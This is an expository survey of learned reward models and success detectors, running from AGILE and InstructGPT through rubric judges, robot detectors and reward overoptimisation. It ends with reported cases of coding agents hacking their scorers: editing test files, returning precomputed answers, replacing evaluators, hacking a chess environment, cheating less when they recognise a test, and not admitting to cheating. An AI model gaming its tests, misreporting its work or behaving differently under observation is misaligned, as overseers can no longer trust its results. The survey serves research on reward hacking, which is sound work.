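Jan Leike of DeepMind, who co-wrote the AGILE paper, was also the first author of *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), published the same year. It sets out a research agenda for creating agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions. Like AGILE, it separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it: a reward model trained on the user's feedback provides the objective, and reinforcement learning trains the agent to meet it. The paper cites AGILE as an example of learning a reward from goal states, as a precedent for making the reward depend on an instruction, and for the idea that a learned reward might generalise more easily than behaviour.

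The agenda states two assumptions. The first is that "we can learn user intentions to a sufficiently high accuracy". The second is that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the behaviour that leads to it. If so, people can train agents to do things that people couldn't do themselves. Leike and colleagues give yes-or-no questions as an exception, since checking a bare "yes" is as hard as answering the question.

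The agenda was more cautious about transfer than the slogan "what generalises better than how" suggests. It argued that a change of setting is a worse problem for the reward model than for the policy, because further training can sometimes repair the policy if the reward model still works. The evidence was AGILE's experiment with immovable squares, where further training only partly repaired the policy. The agenda also distinguished reward gaming from reward tampering and suggested a protected channel for instructions, but it relied mainly on the reward model being right.

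Some outcomes are too complex for a person to judge alone. For these, Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, in which agents trained on simpler tasks help the user evaluate the next agent. To judge an agent that writes fantasy novels, for example, the user could have other agents summarise the plot and check the grammar. Leike and colleagues left open whether the helper agents' mistakes would accumulate.

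Four years later Leike was one of the leaders of the OpenAI team that built InstructGPT, an early language model trained to follow written instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, took their aim of acting in accordance with the user's intention from the 2018 agenda. Their reward model r(x, y) scores a response y to a prompt x. People ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and training made the following loss small for each pair:

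−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here y₁ is the response the person preferred, y₂ is the other one, and σ turns the difference in scores into a probability. If the preferred response scores one point higher, the model assigns the person's choice a probability of 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31.

Like AGILE's, this reward model took the instruction as an input, so one network could judge every request. But it had no finished arrangements to compare with. It predicted the choices of the labellers it was trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. Both figures are well below AGILE's 99.5%, but the labellers agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. A line of code defined "above" in AGILE's grid, whereas requests like "write a short story about a bear" often had no single intention for the model to learn. That makes it hard to say what a "sufficiently high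 accuracy" would be.

InstructGPT clearly inherited the aim of the 2018 agenda, through a citation and through Leike himself, but it probably didn't inherit AGILE's technique. Ouyang and colleagues took their method from earlier work on learning from human preferences in video games, simulated robotics and text summaries, and they mention AGILE only once, in a list of papers on navigation. The distinction between what to do and how to do it also mattered little for InstructGPT. It wrote one response and received one reward per episode, so the response was both the behaviour and the outcome. The distinction became important again when language models began to act over many steps.

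### Written criteria and model judges

Where no program can check a language model agent's work, a common source of reward is a rubric, a list of written criteria for one task. A second language model, the judge, reads the agent's work and decides which criteria it meets. In Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, the basic reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

r = Σ wⱼ cⱼ / Σ wⱼ

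Here cⱼ is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight, such as 1.0 for an essential criterion and 0.3 for an optional one. With two essential criteria and one optional one, a response that meets one essential criterion and the optional one gets 1.3 / 2.3, or about 0.57. A programmed reward is the special case of a single criterion that code can check.

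*Grad2Reward* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the judge outputs "True" or "False" for each criterion and "True" earns that criterion's weight. This closely resembles applying AGILE's 0.5 threshold to each item on a checklist. Because the judge is pretrained, it doesn't need AGILE's 100,000 examples.

Gunjal and colleagues trained a small language model on medical questions in this way and tested it on HealthBench, which uses physicians' criteria to grade responses in clinical conversations. It scored 35.9%, compared with 20.4% for imitating expert answers and 23.9% for using rewards from a judge that rated each answer from 1 to 10. The 35.9% came from a variant in which the judge saw the whole rubric and gave one overall rating. A variant with fixed weights was easier to inspect but more brittle. HealthBench also grades by rubric, which favours a model trained on rubrics. On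 multiple-choice science questions, the method improved on plain ratings by at most 7% in relative terms.

The quality of the rubrics mattered a good deal. The 35.9% came from rubrics that a language model wrote with access to a reference answer. Rubrics written by people gave 34.8%, and rubrics that a language model wrote without a reference answer gave 32.0%. Much of the information about what a good answer contains therefore still came from people.

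Researchers now also train agents with rubrics. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context* (2026) has GPT-5 write a rubric from the task description before training begins, and a judge scores everything the agent did against it. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) uses 10 to 40 expert-written criteria for each of its instruction-following tasks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining rubrics with a programmed check worked better than using either alone.

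These methods differ on how much to reward the way an agent works, as opposed to what it achieves. *DRACO* (2026) tells its rubric writer that what the agent achieved matters more than how it reasoned, which is also AGILE's position. *TRCA* (2026) scores each step because complete successes are rare in long tasks. It gives credit for finding relevant information and penalizes actions that the environment can't execute.

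The most careful attempt to score both process and outcome is the Universal Verifier, a judge for web-browsing agents described in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma et al., 2026). It gives a process score for how well the agent carried out each part of the task, and a separate yes or no for whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that finds the right product but hits a login wall can get full marks for process and still fail on outcome. The verifier writes its rubric before it sees what the agent did, because rubrics written afterwards tended to fit the agent's behaviour. It also checks for unrequested side effects, such as buying a warranty along with the product.

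Rosset and colleagues compared its verdicts on outcomes with human labels, on 140 task attempts labelled in-house and 106 labelled by outside annotators. The first figure in each cell is for the in-house set:

| Judge | Failures it passed | Successes it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% |
| WebJudge | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% |
| Universal Verifier | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% |

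The older judges passed so many failures that an agent could collect a lot of reward from them without doing the task. The Universal Verifier almost never passed a failure, but it rejected nearly a third of real successes. Its advantage didn't come only from a stronger underlying model. When WebJudge ran on the same model, its false positive rate on the in-house set fell to 7%, but it rejected 57% of successes.

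The experiment also bears on the assumption that judging is easier than doing. The outside annotators first judged each attempt without seeing the verifier's reasoning. They then read it and changed 16.6% of their verdicts on outcomes, nearly always from success to failure, after it drew their attention to something they had missed. Checking a long series of screenshots is evidently not easy for people. The experiment is also a small example of recursive reward modelling, since an AI system helped people evaluate an agent, although some annotators may have deferred to a confident explanation.

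Other judges also tend to pass work that merely sounds successful. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, give the example of an agent that ends with a polished confirmation after the booking has failed. They had a model repeatedly revise its rubric against attempts whose true outcomes they knew. The share of failures that the judge passed fell from 17.3% to 11.5%, but this is weak evidence because the difference was only three attempts. As in AGILE, the judge learns what success means from labelled outcomes, but here the result is a text that people can read and correct.

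AGILE was meant to spare designers the work of writing an interpreter, but the Universal Verifier requires some of that work again. One expert spent three weeks developing its roughly 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts, though it covers web tasks in general, whereas a programmed reward covers one. Writing the prompts involves deciding how to interpret English, much as Bahdanau and colleagues did with "above". For example, if a user asks for a table through one booking site and the agent uses another, Rosset and colleagues assumed that most users would accept the result unless they had said otherwise. They also had an AI agent try to write the prompts from scratch. It reached about 70% of the expert's quality in 5% of the time, but it missed the design decisions that had helped most. When it started from the expert's version, it improved on it.

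## How agents fool learned success detectors

The early mistakes of AGILE's reward model did no lasting harm, partly because AGILE kept retraining the model on states the agent had just visited. If a success detector's mistakes go uncorrected, the agent can learn to trigger them, because a false positive earns the same reward as a real success.

### How a 99% accurate detector can mostly reward failures

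Suppose a robot is learning to push a mug onto a coaster. It starts by moving more or less at random, so only 0.1% of the states it visits are successes. A success detector looks at the camera image of each state. It catches 97% of the successes and wrongly passes 1% of the failures. Over 100,000 states, this gives:

| | Detector answers "success" | Detector answers "failure" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 successes | 97 | 3 |
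| 99,900 failures | 999 | 98,901 |

The detector is right 98,998 times, so it is 99% accurate. But it rewards 1,096 states, and 999 of them, or 91%, are failures. Accuracy is a poor guide here, since a detector that always answered "failure" would be right 99.9% of the time and teach the robot nothing. In general, the share of rewarded states that are failures is

(1 − p)f / (pt + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of visited states that are successes, t is the share of successes the detector catches, and f is the share of failures it passes. For even half of the rewarded states to be successes, f would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1%.

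These figures describe the robot before training. The 1% is an average over the states an untrained policy visits, and the errors are probably not spread evenly across them. Perhaps most occur when the gripper holds the mug between the camera and the coaster, so the mug only looks as if it is in place. If that position is easier to reach than the coaster, the robot will get its first rewards there. Training then makes the actions that led there more likely, so the robot returns more often and the detector's false positive rate rises, even though the detector hasn't changed.

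Training can also go well. If the robot finds the coaster early, and successes rise to 10% of the states it visits while the detector's error rates stay the same, failures make up only 8.5% of the rewarded states. The outcome depends on how easily the robot can reach states that the detector wrongly rewards, and how much reward they give compared with real success.

### Training the detector on the policy's own failures

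An obvious way to build a success detector is to train it once on examples of success and failure. In *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) warned that an agent can learn to exploit such a detector, just as it can exploit a hand-written reward. They compared a fixed detector with their method, VICE, which keeps retraining the detector. Each agent had a single goal and took no instructions, but a detector that reads instructions can fail in the same way.

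The fixed detector learned from success examples and an equal number of states that a random policy had visited. A random policy rarely gets close to the goal, so the training data contained few near misses and few of the odd positions that a half-trained policy reaches. VICE starts with the same success examples but uses states visited by the policy in training as its failures. It runs the policy, trains the detector to tell the visited states from the success examples, trains the policy on the updated detector, and repeats. When the policy finds a state that fools the detector, that state joins the next batch of failures and its score falls.

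The researchers measured how far from the goal each agent ended up, averaged over five runs. The ranges cover two versions of the objective, one that asks for success at every step and one that asks for it at least once:

| Task | Fixed detector | VICE | True yes-or-no reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer a point through a maze | 0.35–0.37 | 0.20–0.23 | 0.11 |
| Walk a four-legged "ant" to a spot | 2.71–3.93 | 0.62–0.64 | 1.01–1.61 |
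| Push a cylinder with a robot arm | 0.25 | 0.09–0.11 | 0.17 |

The ant started 3 metres from its goal, so with the fixed detector it finished about as far away as it began, or further. On the two harder tasks, agents trained with VICE did better than agents trained on the true reward. The true reward is zero until the agent reaches the goal, whereas VICE's estimate of success can rise as the agent gets closer. VICE also changed the form of the detector, so the experiment doesn't show that the fresh failures caused the whole improvement.

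The new form limits the harm done when the policy's own successes count as failures. Where AGILE discarded the agent's highest-scoring states, VICE defines the detector's output as

D(s, a) = p(s, a) / (p(s, a) + π(a | s))

where p is the learned estimate of success and π(a | s) is the policy's own probability of taking action a in state s. If both are 0.3, D is 0.5, which is the right output when an action is equally typical of the success examples and of the policy. The detector can therefore stop telling the two apart without p falling to zero, so a success can keep its high score after the policy has learned to produce it.

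VICE needs no human labels during training, but it needs many examples of success beforehand. Fu and colleagues used 500 for the ant, 1,000 for the maze and 10,000 for the robot arm. VICE also learned from millions of steps of experience, which is practical in a simulator but may not be on a physical robot.

### Asking a person about the states that score highest

Some of the same researchers used the method on a real robot arm the next year. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, gave the detector 80 pictures of success for each task. At fixed intervals during training, the robot showed a person a picture of the highest-scoring state since its last question and asked whether it was a success.

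Singh and colleagues found that asking about the cases the classifier was least sure of didn't work very well. This is the usual advice in active learning, the study of which examples are most worth labelling, and it makes sense when the aim is a classifier that is accurate everywhere. But the aim here was to stop the policy from exploiting false positives. These are by definition states the detector passes, and the policy is trained to reach the states with the highest scores. In the mug example, questions about borderline pictures could leave the highest-scoring of the 999 errors uncorrected. Asking about high-scoring states also turns up more successes, which are rare and so more useful to label than failures.

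The researchers compared four ways of training, with ten trials for each result:

| Task | Questions | Robot time | Fixed detector | VICE alone | Questions alone | VICE with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 1.5 hours | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | 4 hours | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book in an empty slot on a shelf | 75 | 3 hours | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

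The fixed detector failed on every task, while the combination succeeded on all of them with a person judging only 0.2–0.4% of the robot's steps. The cloth task also showed how a programmed reward can go wrong. When the researchers rewarded the gripper for reaching its final position, it moved there in a straight line and left the cloth undraped.

In the combined method, the questions helped only when the person answered "yes", which added a new example of success from a situation the robot had actually reached. VICE already treats every state the policy visits as a failure, so a "no" answer changed nothing. The mug result suggests that the added examples were valuable, since VICE without them never succeeded. The version without VICE used "no" answers to remove false positives, but it failed completely on the bookshelf, probably because 75 labels were too few to cover everything the robot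 tried.

This remedy requires an available person and a picture clear enough to judge. If the mug only appears to be on the coaster, the same image may fool both the person and the detector. Singh and colleagues considered even around 50 questions per run a burden, and each new task needed its own set because what the detector learned on one task did not transfer to another.

### A reward model that worked until it was frozen

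*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) tested how much it matters to keep correcting the reward model throughout training, using nine video games. The agents never saw the score. The reward model learned from comparisons between pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long, and most of the comparisons came from a program with access to the game's true score. The fullest schedule used 6,800 comparisons, with 500 at the start and the rest spread over training, always on clips of the agent's current behavior.

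The researchers then took the reward model from their best run on each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside a reward model that was still being updated, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. As training went on, the reward from the frozen model rose while the game score collapsed, because the agent had found ways of playing that earned high reward from the model but lost points.

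Most of the frozen reward models trained on score-based comparisons tracked the true score reasonably well when tested on play by the successful agents they had been used to train. But the comparisons had corrected errors only in the parts of the game that the original agent visited. A new agent, starting from scratch, could reach parts where no clips had been compared. A reward model that worked well for one agent can therefore be unsafe for another, even on the same task.

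Ibarz and colleagues found no persistent reward hacking when feedback continued during training. Once an exploit became common in the agent's play, it appeared in the clips, and the annotator could mark it down. The score still fell temporarily at times as the modelled reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors. Human annotators also did clearly worse than the annotating program in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. They tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and this created "reward pits" that trapped it in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. So the evidence that feedback during training prevents reward hacking comes mostly from experiments where the annotator was a program with access to the right answers and not subject to fatigue.

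In the reward modelling agenda that Leike and colleagues published the same month, the user keeps giving feedback while the reward model and the agent learn at the same time. They also pointed out that a separate reward model lets researchers tell whether the policy or the reward is at fault. In the Atari runs with a frozen reward model, the reward was at fault, since the agents were earning high rewards from the model.

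Fresh failures, questions about high scorers and continuing feedback all correct the detector on states that the current policy reaches, so they can only help after the policy has reached a state that misleads it. In Atari, this means losing a few games, but a robot may already have broken something, and a software agent may already have sent an email it shouldn't have.

Ibarz and colleagues also tried choosing clips by uncertainty, measured by how much several reward models disagreed. This worked no better than choosing at random, and it slowed training. Together with the robot experiments, this is decent evidence that a detector's uncertainty is a poor guide to where a policy will exploit it, since uncertainty can be low for the very states the detector gets wrong.

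### What robots use success detectors for now

The detectors of 2018 and 2019 each learned one task. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (2023), Du, Konyushkova and colleagues used DeepMind's Flamingo, a vision-language model, meaning a pretrained network that takes images as well as text. They fine-tuned it on human judgments and asked it whether an agent had carried out the instruction. The fine-tuned model worked for agents in a simulated household, real robots, and videos of people. It also beat purpose-built reward models when the wording or the appearance of the scene was new. Felix Hill, who had also worked on AGILE, was a co-author.

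The harm from a false positive depends on how the detector is used. One common use is to sort recorded attempts before training on them. In *RoboCat*, Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues (2023) trained detectors on attempts in which crowdworkers had marked the moment of success. The detectors then labelled new data for an agent that controlled several kinds of robot arm, and determined when to reset the scene. For the final results, the researchers counted successes by hand for accuracy.

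When a false success gets into training data, the next policy learns to imitate a failure. Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, simulated a two-armed robot and used a simple check on its joint readings to detect success. Among 500 attempts that passed the check on each task, 47.6% had failed to transfer a cube and 31.8% had failed to insert a peg. These rates depend on how loose the check was and how much the experiment disturbed the objects, so they don't estimate how many false successes real datasets contain.

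A second detector that saw only the joint movements caught 97% of the false successes with the cube but 65% with the peg. One that used the final camera image caught 99% and 94%. The joint movements are much the same whether a peg is in its socket or almost in, so the robot generally needs the camera image to tell the difference. Even the 65% is optimistic, because the simulator had no sensor noise. Bedi found that the joint signal depended on differences of around one part in a thousand, which a real robot's sensors would probably miss.

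Success detectors can also be used to decide when a step is finished. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, examined systems in which a vision-language model plans a task as a series of short commands and a second model moves the robot's arms. A success detector can signal when the planner should issue the next command. The researchers corrupted 10%, 30% and 50% of the detector's answers. At 10%, the robot did slightly better than with no corruption. At higher rates, false positives severely hurt performance because the planner moved on before a step was finished, for example while a banana was still on the table. False negatives did only moderate harm, since the robot kept trying and a later check usually corrected the error.

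Hu and colleagues warn that the errors they introduced were independent of one another. A real detector that misjudges one image will probably misjudge the next, nearly identical one, so a robot could stay stuck on a finished command for a long time. Another reason a 10% error rate was harmless here, when 1% could ruin the training of the mug-pushing robot, is that the errors were random and no policy was being trained to trigger them.

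### Vision-language models as the reward

Vision-language models used as a source of reward have failed in the same way as fixed detectors. *RoboReward* (2026) tested Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robotics, and found that it gave full marks to an attempt that ended with the robot still holding a toy monkey above the towel where it was meant to place the toy. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a policy trained on a vision-language model's judgments earned more and more reward on a task called Assemble-Nut without ever completing it.

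The broadest test covered 40 tasks, in simulation and on a real table. In *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026), robots started from random movements and learned only from a model's estimate of their progress. They reached a 50% success rate on seven tasks with GPT-5 as the judge and on five with Gemini. Both models are older now, but they were far better at describing images than anything available in 2018. The robots failed mainly through reward hacking, where estimated progress was high but real success was low. The judges missed brief events, misread objects partly out of view, and gave credit for positions that merely looked close to the goal.

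The researchers' own judge, SOLE-R1, reached the same mark on 24 tasks. They trained it on videos of both good and imperfect attempts, and made the imperfect ones by adding random movements to expert demonstrations or playing parts of them backwards. Leaving out the imperfect attempts increased reward hacking substantially. This method is close to the idea behind VICE, except that the failures are generated before the policy is trained instead of coming from the policy during training. The generated failures can't cover everything a policy will try, and Schroeder and colleagues say that robots can still exploit SOLE-R1's errors in unfamiliar conditions.

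An easier fix is to require more confidence from the detector. *VLAW* (2026) reports that a vision-language model overpredicted success when asked for a plain yes or no, and that accepting only answers with a "yes" probability above 0.8 substantially reduced false positives. This threshold helps when sorting data, but it offers weaker protection when a policy trains against the detector for a long time, because the policy can learn to produce failures that score above 0.8.

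### The right action on the wrong drawer

A reward model can also fail while every metric its designers watch is improving. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated robot to follow the instruction to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using rewards from Robometer, a general-purpose reward model for robots. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%. But the share of attempts in which the robot failed and opened the upper drawer instead rose by 10.9 points, from 14.1%. Training on the simulator's true record of success raised the success rate by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures almost unchanged.

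The same thing happened on a physical robot arm. In 120 trials of each kind of policy, training on Robometer raised the success rate from 10.8% to 17.5%, but also raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer from 8.3% to 24.2%. Policies trained on true success opened the wrong drawer in 10.0% of trials. A second reward model, RoboReward-8B, had a similar effect in simulation.

Luo and colleagues explain this with a standard result about reinforcement learning that penalises a policy for moving far from where it started. The best policy under such a penalty produces each possible attempt τ with probability

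π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) exp(r(τ) / β)

where π₀ is the starting policy, r(τ) is the attempt's reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In the early stages, a type of outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward is above the average for all attempts. On the drawer task, Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, while the average over everything was 0.32. The remaining failures, in which the robot mostly achieved very little, must have averaged about 0.18. Training therefore replaced these with successes and wrong drawers alike. Robometer didn't need to prefer the wrong drawer. It was enough that opening any drawer looked much better than fumbling.

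This also explains why Robometer passed the usual accuracy check. Given a random success and a random failure, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, this fell to 54%, close to chance, but such failures were too few to lower the overall figure much. When the researchers changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. It had learned to recognize a drawer being opened, but not whether it was the drawer named in the instruction. In 2017, the programmed reward in DeepMind's virtual room handled this case by giving −1 for the wrong object.

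This explanation gives designers a test they can run before training. They record 120 to 512 attempts by the starting policy, label the wrong-object failures, and compare the average reward for those failures with that of the attempts the failures could replace. In nine studies, the test correctly predicted whether training would make wrong-object failures more common, and the researchers made seven of those predictions in advance. In one block-stacking set-up where the test predicted an increase, the share of attempts in which the robot stacked the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69%. In two similar set-ups where it predicted no increase, these mistakes disappeared.

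They also found a fix that needs no human labels. After each attempt, the simulator puts every object that the instruction didn't name back where it started and redraws the pictures, and Robometer scores the new pictures instead. Opening the upper drawer earns no reward, because the drawer hasn't moved in the new pictures. In the stacking set-up that had gone wrong, this removed the mistakes and raised success from 19% to 82%. On the physical arm, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials. The fix works only when training in a simulator that can move objects back, and it covers only errors that involve moving the wrong object. The advance test is more general, but someone still has to think of a kind of failure before labelling it.

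## Reward hacking by language model agents against the earlier record

In the Atari experiments of 2018, agents trained on a frozen reward model earned more and more reward while their game scores collapsed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the same effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and found formulas for how far training can go before the true score starts to fall. The formulas fit the single written responses they came from, but they are a poor guide to agents that can read or edit their grader's code.

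### How much training an imperfect reward can take

Measuring over-optimisation requires a true score to compare with the reward model's, and paying people to provide one at every stage would have cost too much. Gao and colleagues instead used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses to written requests, and the researchers used most of these labels to train smaller "proxy" models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

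They optimised either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n responses and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. They measured how far the result had moved from the starting policy π₀ by the KL divergence:

KL = average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the new policy's responses y

For best-of-n sampling this equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for the best of 1,000 responses and 10 for the best of 60,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R followed these curves:

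best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α reflects how fast the true score improves at first, and β how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, and the improvement falls to zero at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, the peak comes at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the improvement falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000.

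Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, though Gao and colleagues warned that this might depend on their settings. They also used the formula to estimate how much fresh feedback, which had worked in Atari, would help. They calculated, under simplifying assumptions, that covering the same distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final score by βd log k, or about 1.4βd for four rounds. They did not test this prediction.

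*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the finding by fitting the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train no separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a law that accounts for how much preference data the proxy was trained on. This law fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model very closely.

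Gao and colleagues acknowledged two limits of their experiment. They treated the gold model as correct by definition, so the results don't cover cases where the labels themselves are wrong, such as when people thought a robot hand was grasping a ball but it only appeared to be. Their language models were also too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. The researchers expected that later models might be able to, and warned that the formulas might then no longer hold.

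### Coding agents that pass the tests without doing the task

Developers usually grade a coding agent with tests that run its program and compare the output with an expected answer. These tests are a return to the programmed rewards of 2017. A camera-based detector can wrongly register a task as finished because of a badly placed gripper. Tests avoid that error, but they check only what their author thought to check.

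*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 hacked the scoring of software and AI research tasks. In a task that required a fast program, o3 wrote code that found and returned the answer the scoring system had already computed. On HCAST, a large set of software tasks, o3 hacked the scoring in 0.7% of runs. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, hacking was more than 43 times as common, and o3 did it in every run of one task. METR suggests that hacking was more common there because o3 could see the whole scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may also have drawn o3's attention to the possibility. The RE-Bench tasks were also harder.

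The true rates may be much higher. METR looked for hacking by inspecting unusually high scores and by having another model read the transcripts. When it tried both methods on runs by an older Claude model, two cases were found by both, two only by the transcript review, and one only by the score inspection.

Early cases of reward hacking can be explained by the agent not knowing what its designers wanted. The agent that gamed the boat-racing game CoastRunners, for example, had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game were or how people meant it to be played. A lack of such knowledge doesn't explain o3's behaviour. METR asked it ten times whether one of its hacking plans followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time, though on some other tasks it reliably said yes. Telling it not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried this, with 20 runs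 per prompt. It also hacked in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences.

In these tests, o3 received a score but no reward. METR infers that the model learned the habit in training, where similar tricks would have earned reward.

A high score can also come from a clever but honest solution, so someone has to decide which runs count as hacks. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem in *ImpossibleBench* by making honest success impossible. They took tasks from two coding benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written specification, for example by expecting 5 from a function that should return 4. They told the models to follow the specification, so any run that passed had cheated. Failed attempts to cheat don't count, so the rates understate how often models try to cheat.

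On SWE-bench tasks, which involve fixing real software projects, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time when one expected value in the tests was wrong and 54% of the time when the tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained programming problems with one wrong value, it cheated 2.9% of the time. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters over-optimised by almost the same amount.

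Simple changes to the instructions sometimes had a large effect. These are cheating rates on tasks with contradictory tests:

| Change | Tasks | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter prompt | Short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter prompt | Short problems | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Stricter prompt | Software projects | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter prompt | Software projects | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
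| Option to stop and call for a person | Software projects | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and call for a person | Software projects | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The loosest prompt asked the model to follow the specification and pass all the tests. Since it couldn't do both, calling the result cheating is a bit harsh. The strictest prompt told the model to stop and explain if the tests were wrong, so the cheating that remained is harder to excuse.

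These results seem to conflict with METR's finding that instructions barely helped. One possible reason is that METR's prompts only forbade hacking, while the strict prompt and the option to stop also gave the model something else to do. But the option to stop helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less than the OpenAI models, so this can't be the whole explanation.

### Have newer models stopped?

Reward hacking rates in 2026 vary enormously between models. METR found more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The cheating made the model's ability very hard to measure. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that the model could handle tasks of either about 11 hours of human working time or far more.

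In December, the security company Gray Swan published a comparison of 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The test runs each model on 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats every variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The test counts more kinds of behavior as cheating than fooling a scorer. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using. The rates are not comparable with those from ImpossibleBench because of this broader definition and because every ImpossibleBench task is impossible.

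The low figures are encouraging, but they may partly reflect models recognising a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 also misreported numbers in its own code, so some dishonest runs looked honest until peralice checked them closely.

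Asking a model afterwards does not reliably reveal whether it tried to cheat. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, since they often described the action as allowed.

There is also evidence that learning to cheat can affect other behaviour. An Anthropic study from August 2026 found that models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misconduct, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The early experiments had no comparable result. A robot that learned to fool its mug detector got better at fooling it and had few other ways to misbehave.

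### When the agent can reach its grader

Leike and colleagues' 2018 agenda distinguished reward tampering, which interferes with the process that computes the reward, from reward gaming, which exploits errors in what that process measures. It called the existing examples of tampering "somewhat contrived", which was reasonable at the time. An agent in a grid world or an Atari game normally had no action that could change the reward code, so a researcher who wanted to study tampering had to make it possible.

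A coding agent often works in the same folders as its tests. Zhong and colleagues gave their agents permission to edit the test files, because programmers commonly have it, but told them not to use it. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mostly by editing the tests anyway, which accounted for over 79% of their cheating on the tasks with contradictory tests. The OpenAI models more often left the files alone and cheated in other ways, such as recognising a particular test and returning the expected answer. METR also saw o3 replace an evaluator with one that always gave a perfect score.

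Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, describes a similar case in which the research group Palisade told models to win at chess against a program they couldn't beat. The model o3 hacked the game environment in 88% of its runs, for instance by editing the file that stored the board, and it never won a normal game. An earlier model, o1-preview, tried to hack in 36% of 123 runs.

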